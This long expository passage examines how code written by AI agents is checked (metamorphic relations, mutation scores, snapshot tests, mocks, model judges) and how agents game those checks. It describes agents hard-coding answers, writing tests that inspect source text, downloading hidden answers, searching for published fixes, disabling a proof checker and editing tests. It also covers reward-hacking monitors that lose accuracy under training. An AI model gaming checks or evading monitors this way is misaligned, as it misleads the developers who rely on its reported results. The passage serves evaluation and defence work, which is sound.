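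The code that checks a relation can also be at fault. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with fuzz drivers, short programs that feed generated data to a library and usually report only crashes. Three language models proposed 3,475 relations for ten drivers, and a manual review found 77.3% of the relations applicable. The models then wrote 12,351 new drivers to check relations, but only 50.4% passed the researchers' compilation and runtime checks.

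False alarms are more common when the outputs are ordinary language. Terragni reports a study that ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, with relations such as "a paraphrase should not change the answer". The researchers examined 937 violations by hand and found that about 62% were genuine. A paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, and two differently worded answers can both be acceptable. The outputs of a function such as `merge` are much easier to compare.

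### Relations with proofs

In some fields, a tester can prove that a relation is valid instead of relying on a model's judgement. Li and Hai (2026) do this in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*. In their setting, a user describes a decision in words, such as how many loaves and rolls a bakery should make from 200 kilograms of flour to earn the most money. A language model turns the description into equations and inequalities, and a standard program called a solver finds the best plan.

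Each number in the description has a role, such as a limit, a requirement or a cost, and these roles imply relations between inputs and outputs. If the bakery gets more flour, its maximum profit cannot fall, whatever the other numbers are, because every plan that was possible before is still possible. Li and Hai prove a set of such relations, so a model that uses every number in its stated role can never violate them. On 326 correct models, their tests raised no false alarms.

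They compared this with an existing approach that makes an extreme change to a limit and flags the model if the result moves by less than 5%. That approach wrongly flagged 54.9% of the same correct models. A correct model can fail this check if, for example, the bakery has so much more flour than it can use that even a large cut in the supply doesn't affect its profit.

The tests missed many of the 6,947 errors that Li and Hai planted in the correct models. They caught 56.1% of the errors of the five main types, such as leaving out a constraint or minimising instead of maximising. Some planted errors of the detectable types did not change the best value for the original numbers, so comparing that value with a known right answer would not reveal them. The tests caught 40.4% of these.

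Li and Hai also prove that certain errors are undetectable:

- If a model doubles every profit, all plans keep their order and the best plan stays the same. Relations that compare results cannot reveal this, but it does not affect the decision either.
- If a model contains an extra constraint that makes no difference on any tested input, its results match those of a correct model on all of them. The constraint might still matter on an input that nobody tested.
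- If a model uses ten times the stated amount of flour per loaf, tests that vary only this number cannot reveal the error, because needing more flour still never increases the profit.

The experiments agreed with the proofs, as the tests caught none of the first two kinds of error. Li and Hai have another relation for errors like the one in flour per loaf. If loaves and rolls play the same part in the problem, swapping all the loaf numbers with all the roll numbers should leave the maximum profit unchanged. A model that multiplies only the flour for loaves by ten will usually give a different result after the swap. The tests caught 38.8% of such errors, nearly all of them through this relation.

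Metamorphic tests can also miss numbers written directly into the program. Suppose a model always uses 200 kilograms of flour, whatever limit it receives. When the tester raises the limit, the profit stays the same, which satisfies the rule that it cannot fall. The program that always returns an empty list passes relations on `merge` for a similar reason. To catch this error, the tester needs an input for which the result must change. For example, if the bakery has to make at least one loaf and has no flour, no plan is possible, but the faulty model still produces one. With tests of this kind included, Li and Hai caught 60.8% of the cases where a model ignored a changed limit or requirement.

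These results relied on a separate, correct description of each problem's structure. When the tests took this information from the generated model instead, they still raised no false alarms on the correct models, but they caught 29.2% of all the planted errors, down from 44.5%. They caught none of the missing constraints, because tests based on the model cannot check a constraint that the model omits.

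Proving that a relation is valid also doesn't help if somebody applies it to the wrong number. When a language model had to work out each number's role from the text, the tests flagged 155 of 562 generated models that gave the right answer. Li and Hai had a language model review all 155 flags, then had people review a selection. They found that 23.2% of the flagged models were faulty despite their right answers. The other 76.8% of the flags came from mistakes in reading the text, such as treating the flour per loaf as a limit. Skipping tests when the assigned role conflicted with how the generated model used the number reduced the 155 flags to 13, but it also reduced the share of models with wrong answers that the tests caught, from 27.6% to 15.9%.

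## How each check can itself be gamed

A program that always returns an empty list happens to satisfy all four metamorphic relations for `merge`. An agent that knows which checks it will face could write such a program deliberately. It gains little if doing the task is easier than gaming the checks, so a check's strength depends largely on how much work it takes to pass without doing the task. For `merge`, the comparison is with the work of writing program H, a correct solution in nine lines.

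Unlike properties and metamorphic relations, which check programs, the mutation score evaluates tests. An agent can therefore game it when someone asks the agent to write tests and uses the score to decide whether they are good enough.

### Tests that notice changes in the source text

A test should kill a mutant because the mutant behaves differently from the original program. But every mutant also differs in its source code, and a test can detect that difference without running the program. A suite with such a test gets a mutation score of 100% even if it never checks an output.

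In *Testuary*, Kammler and Sobania (2026) report that language models occasionally wrote tests like this during development of their test generator, also called Testuary, but they give no count. These tests compared the source code, or a short fingerprint of it, with a fixed value. To generate tests for a Python file, Testuary first asks a model for 25 separate test suites and merges them. One agent then adds tests for code that the merged suite doesn't execute, and another adds tests to kill the surviving mutants.

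An agent can write a test that games the mutation score in a few lines, without understanding the program. Improving the tests honestly took far more computation. The phase that targets surviving mutants raised the average score from about 83% to 98.6% and used about 4.1 million tokens per run, two thirds of the total.

Before measuring the score, Testuary removes tests that react to the source text, and it rejects any agent edit that would add one. Equivalent mutants can also catch such tests, because a test that kills one must be reacting to something other than behaviour. Renaming a variable in H produces an equivalent mutant. A tester could include a few of these as decoys and discard any test that fails on them.

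### What a score of 98.6% means

Testuary reached a mutation score of 98.6% on 45 Python files, compared with 68.2% for an earlier tool, CoverUp, using the same model. These suites should detect nearly any later change of the kind that the mutation tool, Cosmic Ray, makes. They are much weaker evidence that the code is correct now, because Testuary drops every test that fails on the current code, including any that fails because the code has a bug. Kammler and Sobania also didn't try the suites on real faults.

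The final mutation score resembles a pass rate on visible tests, because the agent saw the surviving mutants and the tool that showed them also calculated the score. The score was 82.9% before any agent had seen a mutant. Testing with mutants from a different tool, kept hidden from the agent, would show how much of the later gain extends to other code changes.

The figure is also surprisingly high. Kammler and Sobania describe no step for removing equivalent mutants, so if the tests checked only behaviour, at most about 1.4% of the mutants could have been equivalent on average. Published estimates of this share for other tools start at around 2%. Cosmic Ray may make few equivalent mutants in these files, or some tests may check internal details that a correct program could change, like the initial capacity of a list in Google's example. Running the suites on rewritten but correct versions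 of the files would help settle this.

### Tests that record the current output

The first time a snapshot test runs, it saves the program's output. Later runs compare the new output with the saved one. If they differ, the developer either repairs the program or accepts the new output as the next snapshot. Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, measured how these tests score in JavaScript projects. These are the medians:

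| | Snapshot tests only | Other tests only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage (249 projects) | 59.6% | 69.9% | 86.7% |
| Mutation score (51 projects) | 22.2% | 28.8% | 36.5% |
| Mutation score in executed code only | 52.2% | 52.8% | 68.4% |

Snapshot tests scored about as well on mutation testing as tests whose author stated the expected result, and the difference was not statistically significant. A snapshot test involves no judgement about what the output should be, but the mutation score can't be used to tell the two apart, even when the snapshot contains a bug.

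Snapshots are properly used to catch unintended changes, including some that other tests miss. A median of 9.5% of all mutants failed only snapshot tests, and 9.9% failed only the other tests. The study covers ordinary software projects, not agents, and mutation testing worked in only 51 of those projects.

Recording an output as a snapshot takes one line of code and no knowledge of the right answer. Fujita and colleagues surveyed 60 developers, and 32 named ease of implementation as a benefit of snapshot testing. Ten warned that it is easy to overlook a real problem or update a snapshot by accident. An agent with permission to update snapshots can make any failing snapshot test pass without changing the program.

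If a reference solution exists, running the snapshot tests on it will expose wrong answers in the saved outputs. Otherwise, someone who understands the task has to read each saved output at least once and treat every update as a change to the tests. That can be tedious, and 17 of the developers said snapshot results were hard to review.

### Tests that replace the real component

Suppose a booking program fetches intervals from an online calendar and passes them to `merge`. A test of the program can reasonably replace the calendar with a mock, a stand-in that returns fixed values, so that the test doesn't need a network connection. But if the test also replaces `merge` with a mock that always returns `[[1,6]]`, it passes whether the real function is H, G or S.

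Coding agents add mocks to tests more often than other contributors do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits made in 2025 in 2,168 projects. Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for other contributors. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of those by others. The difference was similar in projects where agents were especially active (36% and 28%), so it probably isn't due only to agents working on different kinds of projects.

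Hora and Robbes warn that tests with mocks may be easier to generate but worse at checking how real components work together. They counted mocks but did not measure how many faults the tests missed. They also identified agents by the names attached to commits, so the comparison group may include code that people wrote with an agent's help and committed under their own names.

Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Testing with AI Agents*. Agents' tests were comparable to human-written ones and often increased coverage. The two findings are compatible, because a test can execute much of the booking program while a mock replaces `merge`.

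A mock saves the work of setting up the real component, but it can inflate the mutation score if the tool doesn't mutate that component. Tests that mock `merge` can score well when the tool mutates only the booking program that calls it. If the tool also mutates `merge`, those mutants survive because the mock runs in place of the real function. A tester should mutate the components as well as the code that calls them, and run at least some tests with the real components.

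### Properties that cannot fail

"The output never has more intervals than the input" is true of `merge`. H, G and S all satisfy this property on every input, and so does a program that always returns an empty list. The property is easier to write than the two in the earlier test, one of which works only if the tester thinks of checking half-integers. Both tests produce the same report of 100 inputs and no failures.

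A tester can detect weak properties by running them on programs known to be wrong, such as the five mutants of H in the mutation example. The statement about the number of intervals catches none of these mutants, while Properties 1 and 2 together catch all five.

The same mutants reveal a generator that produces only easy inputs. Suppose it always lists the intervals in order and never puts one inside another. Program S then satisfies both properties. The mutants of H that lack the sort or the maximum also survive, so the score falls from 5/5 to 3/5. An agent can narrow a generator with one line, and may do so by accident. In the experiment by Jing and colleagues, agents often missed bugs because they had excluded the inputs that trigger them.

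A tester can count how many of the generated lists are out of order or have one interval inside another, even without a reference solution. If a generator produces neither kind of list, its author should have to explain why.

A subtler weakness is that the random inputs can be predictable. A computer generates them from a starting number called a seed, and testers often fix the seed so that they can repeat a failure. The test then uses the same 100 inputs each time. An agent that can run the generator can find out what they are, and could write a longer version of G that stores all 100 answers.

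Complete properties offer some protection because the generator supplies inputs without answers. The agent must first work out 100 correct outputs, and the easiest way to do that is to write H. With a weak property, the agent can use any output that satisfies it, even a wrong one. In either case, the tester can fix the problem with almost no effort by choosing a new seed after the agent has finished and recording it so that any failure can be repeated.

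### Programs that normalise their input

G fails the reordering relation because it recognises `[[1,3],[2,6]]` only in that order. Normalising an input means converting its different versions into one standard form. If G normalises each list by sorting it before the lookup, the order no longer matters.

Shifting can be dealt with in much the same way. The program subtracts the smallest start from every endpoint, looks up the result, and adds the same number back to the answer. It can then recognise `[[2,4],[3,7]]` as a shifted copy of the visible test. Removing duplicate intervals takes care of the relation about repeats. Starting from the first visible test, the results change as follows:

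| Version of G | Reorder | Shift | Repeat | Merge twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| With sorting | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| With sorting and shifting | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| With duplicates removed as well | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The last version, N, passes all three visible tests and satisfies the four relations on every input, but it can't merge anything outside its table. Given `[[1,3],[2,7]]`, it returns the list unchanged.

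Each relation requires roughly one more step from the agent. N is about as long as H, so an agent that knows how to merge intervals has no reason to write it. But the number of steps depends on the relations, not on the task's difficulty. If an honest solution took thousands of lines, a few normalising steps and a table could take much less work.

Adding more relations of the same kind does not help much. An agent could evade the relation that multiplies every endpoint by 10 by adding one step that divides out a common factor. A relation that connects a visible test to larger inputs is harder to evade. For instance, merging part of a list of intervals and then merging the result with the rest should give the same answer as merging everything at once.

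A tester could apply this relation to the first visible test and a new interval, `[5,9]`. Given the full list, `[[1,3],[2,6],[5,9]]`, N returns it unchanged. If the tester instead runs N on the first two intervals, N looks up `[[1,6]]`. When the tester adds `[5,9]` to that result and runs N again, it returns `[[1,6],[5,9]]`. The two final results differ, so N fails. To satisfy the relation, a program has to find overlapping intervals inside longer lists and join them, which is most of what H does.

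New inputs with checkable answers make gaming harder even faster. Sorting and shifting reduce the 150 trillion possible lists of six intervals with endpoints from 0 to 20 to about 97 billion different cases, which is far too many to store. One held-out test, such as `[[1,3],[2,7]]`, is enough to reject N, so a tester who uses relations should also check some new inputs in another way.

### How the costs compare

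The table shows what an agent has to do to pass each kind of check without solving the task, and what makes this more expensive:

| Check | What gaming requires | What raises the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | A stored answer for each test | More tests |
| Mutation score | One test that reads the source, or recorded outputs | Decoy mutants and a reference solution |
| Property that the agent writes | A weak statement or easy inputs | Trying the property on wrong programs |
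| Complete property with a known seed | A correct output for each generated input | More inputs, or a new seed |
| Relations that restate the same problem | A normalising step for each relation | Relations that link small inputs to larger ones |
| Complete property with new inputs | Correct outputs for nearly all inputs | A wider range of inputs |

Only the checks in the two rows with complete properties force the agent to produce correct outputs it has not been given. Gaming the other checks takes about as much work on a hard task as on an easy one, while solving the task takes more. A check that seems adequate on short exercises may therefore fail on a large project, even if the agent is no more inclined to cheat there.

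A heuristic can still pass complete properties tested on new inputs if it is right on nearly everything the generator produces. It may take less effort than a full solution, and the user then gets a program that mostly works.

### Rewards built from mutants

Gaming becomes a bigger risk when developers use a check as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempts that get high rewards more likely. Suppose one attempt in a thousand contains a test that reads the source code. A person reviewing a few suites would probably never see it. But if the reward is the plain mutation score, that attempt gets the maximum score, and training will make such tests more common.

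Several groups now train models to write tests this way, with rules meant to prevent gaming. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write one test at a time. The reward depends on what each new test adds:

- If the test fails or doesn't run, the model receives a penalty and the attempt ends.
- If it passes but kills no new mutant, the model receives a penalty that grows with the length of the suite.
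- If it kills new mutants, the reward is α × quality + β × new kills, where α and β are fixed weights and mutants in more complex code count for more.

The quality term favours specific assertions, such as a check for an exact expected value, over vague ones. Zhu and colleagues cap the term so that the model can't keep increasing it by adding assertions.

The trained model's tests killed 74.0% of mutants on the HumanEval+ problems, up from 45.5% for the model it started from. Zhu and colleagues also used the tests to choose the best of ten candidate programs for each problem. The choice was correct on 80 of the 164 problems (48.8%), compared with 75 (45.7%) before training. With 20 candidates, the gain was two problems. Training rewarded killing mutants, and the 28.5-point gain in the kill rate brought only a small gain in recognising correct programs.

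Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, have the model write the whole suite at once. The main part of the reward is:

reward = 0.2 × share of tests that pass on the reference solution + 0.8 × mutation score

The reward gives no weight to coverage because rewarding it "invites gaming". A test can execute a line and assert only that the result is not empty. A suite also earns a bonus if no other suite in the same batch is better without using more tests, or as good with fewer. Further rules penalise individual failing tests and keep the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

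Ockhamareto's tests rejected 44.6% of real wrong answers to programming-contest problems, compared with 32.4% for a version of MIST-RL that Huang and colleagues trained from the same base model. This is better evidence than a mutation score, since people made these mistakes and the reward didn't include them. But on four of the five benchmarks, a smaller share of Ockhamareto's tests passed on the reference solution. The results for three model sizes on the main benchmark show a similar pattern:

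| Parameters | Tests that pass on the reference, before training | After training | Mutation score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.6% | 68.8% | 49.9% |
| 9 billion | 38.3% | 64.2% | 54.3% |
| 27 billion | 54.6% | 60.1% | 61.0% |

Before training, larger models wrote more correct tests. After training, they killed more mutants but wrote fewer correct tests. The weights in the reward may contribute. A suite of three correct tests that kills half the mutants earns 0.60. A suite of three with one wrong test that kills 60% of the mutants earns about 0.61, although it would reject every correct program. The penalty for failing tests counteracts this incentive, and suites that don't run also lower the figures. More demanding tests are probably also harder to get right. Huang and colleagues do not describe the pattern as gaming, but anyone who used these tests to judge agents'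 code would have to remove the wrong ones first.

Kochar, Pinckney and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO with State Mutations*, use a stricter rule for tests of computer hardware. A small model reads a description of a circuit and a possibly faulty design, then writes a test plan in words. A much larger model turns the plan into a test that a computer can run. The reward has four parts:

reward = *r*ₒ + *w* × *r*ₘ + *r*ⱼ + *r*꜀

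Both *r*ₒ and the weight *w* are 1 if the correct design passes and 0 otherwise, and *r*ₘ is the share of mutants that fail. A test that rejects everything therefore earns nothing for the mutants it catches, because *w* is 0. The last two terms give up to 0.8 for quality, as judged by another model, and up to 0.2 for avoiding non-English characters. The small model is also never given the larger model's instructions or the reward formula, so it can less easily write plans that exploit either.

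Training raised the share of plans whose tests passed the correct design from 15.7% to 33.3%. The share whose tests also caught the mutant rose from 6.7% to 13.9%. Even with the stricter rule, the correct design failed the tests from two thirds of the plans.

None of the three papers reports how often a model exploited its reward, with or without these rules, but two describe behaviour close to exploitation. When Zhu and colleagues removed the penalty for redundant tests, the average suite grew from 6.1 tests to 14.2. With one method of calculating the training updates, Kochar and colleagues' model wrote mostly uninformative text, but an occasional high-scoring plan kept up the group's average reward. Changing the method reduced the problem.

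Researchers could measure this directly and fairly simply by training one model with a rule and another without it, then counting the tests that kill equivalent mutants or fail on other correct programs. Helff and colleagues made this kind of comparison for logic puzzles.

### Who writes the check and who sees it

Gaming is easiest when the agent writes the check. It can choose a weak property, record its own output as the expected result, or replace the difficult component with a mock, and an honest agent may do any of these by mistake. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* found that changing how many tests agents wrote did not significantly change their task outcomes. This suggests that users should not treat the number of tests as evidence that the code works, though it doesn't show that the tests were gamed. Someone other than the agent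 should try such tests on a correct program and several incorrect ones before anyone relies on them.

If the agent can see the check but not change it, the risk depends on the kind of check. An agent that sees three fixed tests can write G. Seeing Properties 1 and 2 helps it much less with gaming, because they contain no answers to copy and the tester can draw new inputs afterwards. They may even help the agent write H. The agent can still tailor its program to the generator, for example by handling only endpoints up to 20, so the tester should vary the range without announcing it.

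Seeing the surviving mutants can also help an agent write tests that catch more real bugs. In *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes tests for a Java program and another writes mutants aimed at whatever the tests miss. The tests detected 27 of 50 real bugs when the first agent saw descriptions of the surviving mutants, and 20 when it knew only that some had survived. Part of Testuary's gain from visible mutants could therefore be real, though only a separate check can confirm it.

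Chang and colleagues gave both agents the repaired version of each program and used the faulty version only to score the finished tests, so neither agent had written or seen the code used to score its tests. The agents' tests detected 66.6% of 200 bugs, compared with 44.4% for EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for tests with high coverage. EvoSuite would have ranked first of all the tools on coverage alone. Because the agents started from correct code, these results do not show how well their tests would expose bugs in a new program.

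Hiding a check from the agent has drawbacks. In *ImpossibleBench*, agents solved fewer ordinary tasks when they could not see the tests. A hidden check also becomes less useful each time the agent learns from its results, which is one reason to keep changing checks, as the Qwen Team recommends.

An agent can't object to a mistake in a check it never sees, such as a hidden test that requires `merge` to return the invalid interval `[[3,1]]` unchanged. A developer who hides a check therefore has to investigate the solutions it rejects as well as those it passes.

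## What behavioural tests cannot see

Suppose an agent asked to write `merge` finds program H in a public code library and copies it. H is correct, so the copy passes every valid test, property and metamorphic relation, and no further input can expose it. A user who only needs a working function may not mind. But a benchmark meant to measure whether the agent can write the function gives a misleading result, and rewarding the copy in training teaches the agent to search for code instead of writing it. More inputs also don't help when an agent tampers with the tests, when a request has several reasonable meanings, or when the user cares about something other than behaviour.

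### Correct code from a forbidden source

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs on a benchmark task in which the agent had to group telecom records that refer to the same entity. In one run, the agent wrote a program that worked out the groups from the data. In the other, it downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both runs received full marks. The scoring program worked as intended, but the submitted file did not show how the agent had produced it.

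Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, studied how readily agents look for a published fix. Eight models attempted 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, three times each. The agents had read-only access to files and no network access. Gui had also removed all later versions of the code, so there was no fix to find and the study measures only attempts. Nearly every model searched for a fix, often after an honest effort had stalled. A ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, served as a baseline, and Gui considers its only flagged action ordinary engineering.

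The attempts were concentrated on the harder tasks, but Gui judged difficulty by how much a model's score varied between attempts, and the score on a task that every attempt fails would not vary. Some of the counted actions, such as listing installed software, can be innocent. Gui believes that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers, but the study did not train any models to test this. It also did not include GPT or Qwen models.

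Gui does not count it as cheating when a model remembers a fix from its training data, but such memories can still distort a benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the developers' fix or the exact task wording for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task description never named. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release history, but a log of its commands would not have shown this.

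### Interference with the tests

When an agent copies a fix, the test results are still accurate because the program works, but interference can make every result meaningless. If an agent changes the settings so that failing tests don't run, a property test can report no failures without having checked anything, and a mutation score that relies on the same settings is just as unreliable. A tester therefore has to rule out interference before interpreting the results.

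The usual protection is to run the original tests in a separate environment that the agent can't change. Zheng and colleagues examined six common isolation methods and found that a separate scoring environment removed most of the agent's opportunities to interfere. None of the six helped when the scoring system handled its own errors too leniently, or when the tests failed to capture what the task meant.

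A submission can also affect the check from inside. In one theorem-proving task, the agent's file turned off part of the proof checker, which then accepted an invalid proof even though the checker ran in isolation. For `merge`, a tester can reduce this risk by running the program in a separate process and having it return its answer as plain text. An object whose equality check always returns true would then have no effect, because only the text reaches the comparison.

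### Requests with more than one reasonable meaning

The description of `merge` specifies that intervals sharing an endpoint become one. Suppose the user had asked only for a function that "merges overlapping intervals". One programmer might turn `[1,2]` and `[2,3]` into `[1,3]`, while another might keep them separate because they touch but don't overlap. The second program is the mutant of H that has `<` instead of `<=`.

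The test that kills this mutant is correct under the full description, but under the shorter one it would reject a reasonable program. Property 1 would reject that program too, whereas the four metamorphic relations accept both programs as long as every interval is longer than a single point. None of these results shows what the user wanted. Adding tests can make the problem worse, because each new test may settle another open question the way the test's author prefers.

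In OpenAI's audit of often-failed SWE-bench Verified tasks, 35.5% of the tasks had tests that enforced details of the developers' own solution. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned. A correct program without a function of that name failed before the tests could check its behaviour. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. One such task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

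OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers write these tests to check a specific change, not to define what every correct solution must do. Generated tests can have the same fault and reject correct solutions, as *SWE-ABS* showed.

*The Verification Horizon*, from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a judge built to find such tasks. The judge is an agent that explores the project, reads the tests and can run commands. It decides whether the instructions are clear enough to act on and whether the tests match them. In one unclear task, the whole instruction was "do-while loop", but the tests also required an unrelated operator. Another task referred the reader to comments in a private Slack channel.

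The team compared the judge with human labels using the F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect judge. Versions of the judge scored 91–95% on whether the instructions were clear, but only 75–81% on whether the tests matched them. The version that scored best on matching tests to instructions also saw the developers' fix, which a user asking for new code doesn't have.

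Tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be flawed, so repeated failure does not always mean a task is hard. Training on the tasks the judge approved improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third. Filtering works for a benchmark or a training set because vague tasks can be left out, but a user with a vague request still needs the program, so the agent has to ask what the user meant or state the assumption it made.

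### Maintainability and appearance

Code can behave correctly and still be hard for other people to understand or change. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 contributions written by AI. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimated that maintainers would not accept about half of the contributions that had passed the benchmark's tests.

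Better tests could have caught some of the problems, such as contributions that broke other code or failed at the main task. Poor code quality, another reason for rejection, is much harder to express as a property. METR cautions that the result does not show a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities, because they could not revise their work after feedback as a human contributor would. The agents also date from 2024 and 2025.

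Sometimes the user wants the code to change while its behaviour stays the same. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can move a whole project to a different set of technologies. An agent can pass behavioural tests by copying the old implementation, so a pass doesn't show that the move took place. A tester could search the new code for leftovers from the old technology, but this checks the program's text, not its behaviour.

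Behavioural tests can also miss faults in appearance, since a web page can run without errors and still look wrong. The Qwen Team tried a model judge that receives the page's code and screenshots and scores it against a checklist averaging 26 items. On 671 tasks, the judge ranked eight models in much the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34–41% of head-to-head comparisons. It may therefore be useful for choosing a model but unreliable for deciding which of two pages is better.

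Judges that could not operate the page were also easy to game. When they supplied the reward in training, the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer code. Training with a judge that operated each page in a browser, for instance by clicking buttons and filling in forms, gave better results without the growth in length.

### Suspect behaviour in agents' runs

The Qwen Team also reviewed the full record of its agents' runs on programming tasks from GitHub, including the commands they ran and the files they opened. An automated reviewer looked for seven kinds of suspect behaviour. The table gives the share of runs that showed each one and how often those runs passed the final tests:

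| Behaviour | Share of runs | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Choosing changes by guessing how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing the test settings or environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Searching outside sources for information about the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Obtaining the fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
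| Changing the tests or expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |

Only the runs that searched outside sources or obtained the fix did better than average. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and disabled network access where a task didn't need it, which probably made some of the other shortcuts less rewarding.

Runs in which the agent did not tailor its code to the visible tests passed about 64% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than runs in which it did. Tailoring may not be the cause of this gap, because an agent may start tailoring when it is already stuck. Gui's results suggest that agents also look for the fix more often on hard tasks, so the 72.3% pass rate could understate how much obtaining the fix helps. About a quarter of all successful runs involved tailoring, so passing does not rule it out.

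The categories are also broad, so the figures count behaviour that deserves a closer look, not confirmed cheating. In one case counted as changing the tests, an agent added a new test file to reproduce a bug. The instructions said not to modify the tests, but adding a file is much less serious than weakening an existing test.

### Monitoring agents during training

The Qwen Team added a monitor to the training of its model Qwen-Turbo to discourage shortcuts. The monitor checks the record of each run for patterns such as searching for the original fix, and reduces the reward when it finds one. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent examines recent runs for new kinds of shortcut, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list of patterns.

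These are the average results on three versions of SWE-bench:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without being flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed but flagged as hacking | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Unflagged passes rose by 20 points, so the model apparently learned to solve many of the tasks where it had previously relied on a shortcut. But the total pass rate fell by nearly eight points, and a developer who looked only at the tests would conclude that monitoring had made the model worse.

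The introduction to *The Verification Horizon* credits these gains to the monitor and the task-quality judge together. The experiment compares training with and without the monitor, so it can't show how much the judge contributed.

A larger problem is that the monitor also determines which passes count as hacking. If the model learned a shortcut that the monitor doesn't recognise, the team would count those passes as clean. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor that is accurate before training can become less accurate once a model trains against it. To measure how much cheating really fell, the team would need people or a separate monitor to review a sample of the supposedly clean runs.

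Some monitors may hold up better. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes one that reads the agent's internal states as the agent writes code. Given a random cheating run and a random honest one, this monitor ranks the cheating run as more suspicious 99.7% of the time. It also stayed accurate when the researchers used it as a penalty in training.

### Whether any fixed check can last

The Qwen Team argues that no fixed check can remain effective as models improve. Users often can't fully describe what they want until they see a program that gets it wrong, so every check leaves something out. Training rewards whatever passes the check, including programs that exploit these omissions, and more capable models can find more of them. The team concludes that developers must keep improving their checks alongside their models.

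The paper also cites Rice's theorem as independent support. Under this theorem, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behaviour. But the theorem applies equally to programs by weak and strong models, so it can't show that checks become less effective as models improve. It also doesn't rule out proving that a particular program, such as H, is correct.

The team's training results are better evidence. Without the monitor, the model's pass rate could stay high while its unflagged passes fell sharply late in training, so its test results became a worse guide to honest success. With the monitor, unflagged passes did not fall sharply.

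The team kept updating the monitor and reports no comparison with an unchanged one, so the results don't show that the updates were necessary. The browser-based judge remained useful throughout its own training run, apparently without updates. Neither experiment tested the central claim that a check fails sooner with a more capable model.

The argument is most convincing for checks that cover only part of what the user wants, as most checks on large projects do. It is weaker for complete properties tested on new inputs, because a model that doesn't interfere with the test can pass only by producing correct outputs.

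### What model judges detect

A model judge can read the code, the request and the record of a run, so it can notice problems that never affect the output. Judges made almost no errors on the short contest programs in *EvilGenie*. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) gave judges a harder test, TRACE, in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. Of its 517 records of conversations between a user and a coding agent, 249 are honest and the rest contain exploits of 54 kinds. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the records, with instructions to keep the exploits subtle, and three software engineers checked them.

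The best judge, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it examined one record at a time and 63% when it compared several. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged no honest records in the one-at-a-time test, but it missed most of the exploits. Comparison probably helps because an unusual shortcut is easier to notice beside ordinary work. Comparison helped less when a larger share of the records contained exploits, which could be a problem in training if most of a model's attempts use the same shortcut.

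Deshpande and colleagues also measured how well judges identified the type of exploit once they had detected one. The judges did well on changed tests and stored answers, which are visible in the code. They did much worse on exploits that depend on context, such as misusing a tool to obtain a solution. They also often wrongly classified a run as honest if the user in the record had accepted the result or the agent had openly described its shortcut.

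Some of the errors may come from different definitions. TRACE counts needlessly slow algorithms and excessive comments as exploits, whereas the judges often classified poor code as bad engineering. The records are synthetic, and the judges date from January 2026 or earlier, so newer models may do better on real runs.

A judge also needs the right evidence, and an agent's transcript can omit facts such as which files reached the scoring program. Zheng and colleagues compared two ways of deciding whether an agent had used an available shortcut. A detector that used only the transcript was right 36% of the time, while their own system, which also used records from the computers running the benchmark, was right 96% of the time.

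Judging a whole program is also difficult because the agents doing it can be unreliable. The Qwen Team asked agents to evaluate large projects that other models had written. Early versions of these judges often read the code without running it, and some repaired the program before grading it or made excuses for failed tests. With better instructions, the strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the best of up to four programs about 70% of the time, as measured by the original project's tests, which is not accurate enough to replace tests.

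### Which check covers which failure

The table compares behavioural tests, including properties and metamorphic relations, with model judges and with monitoring of the agent's actions:

| Failure | Behavioural tests | Model judge | Monitoring of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Good, with new inputs | Good on short programs | Limited |
| Features that fail together | Good, if an input combines them | Limited | None |
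| A copied fix | None | Only with a record of the run | Good, unless the model remembered it |
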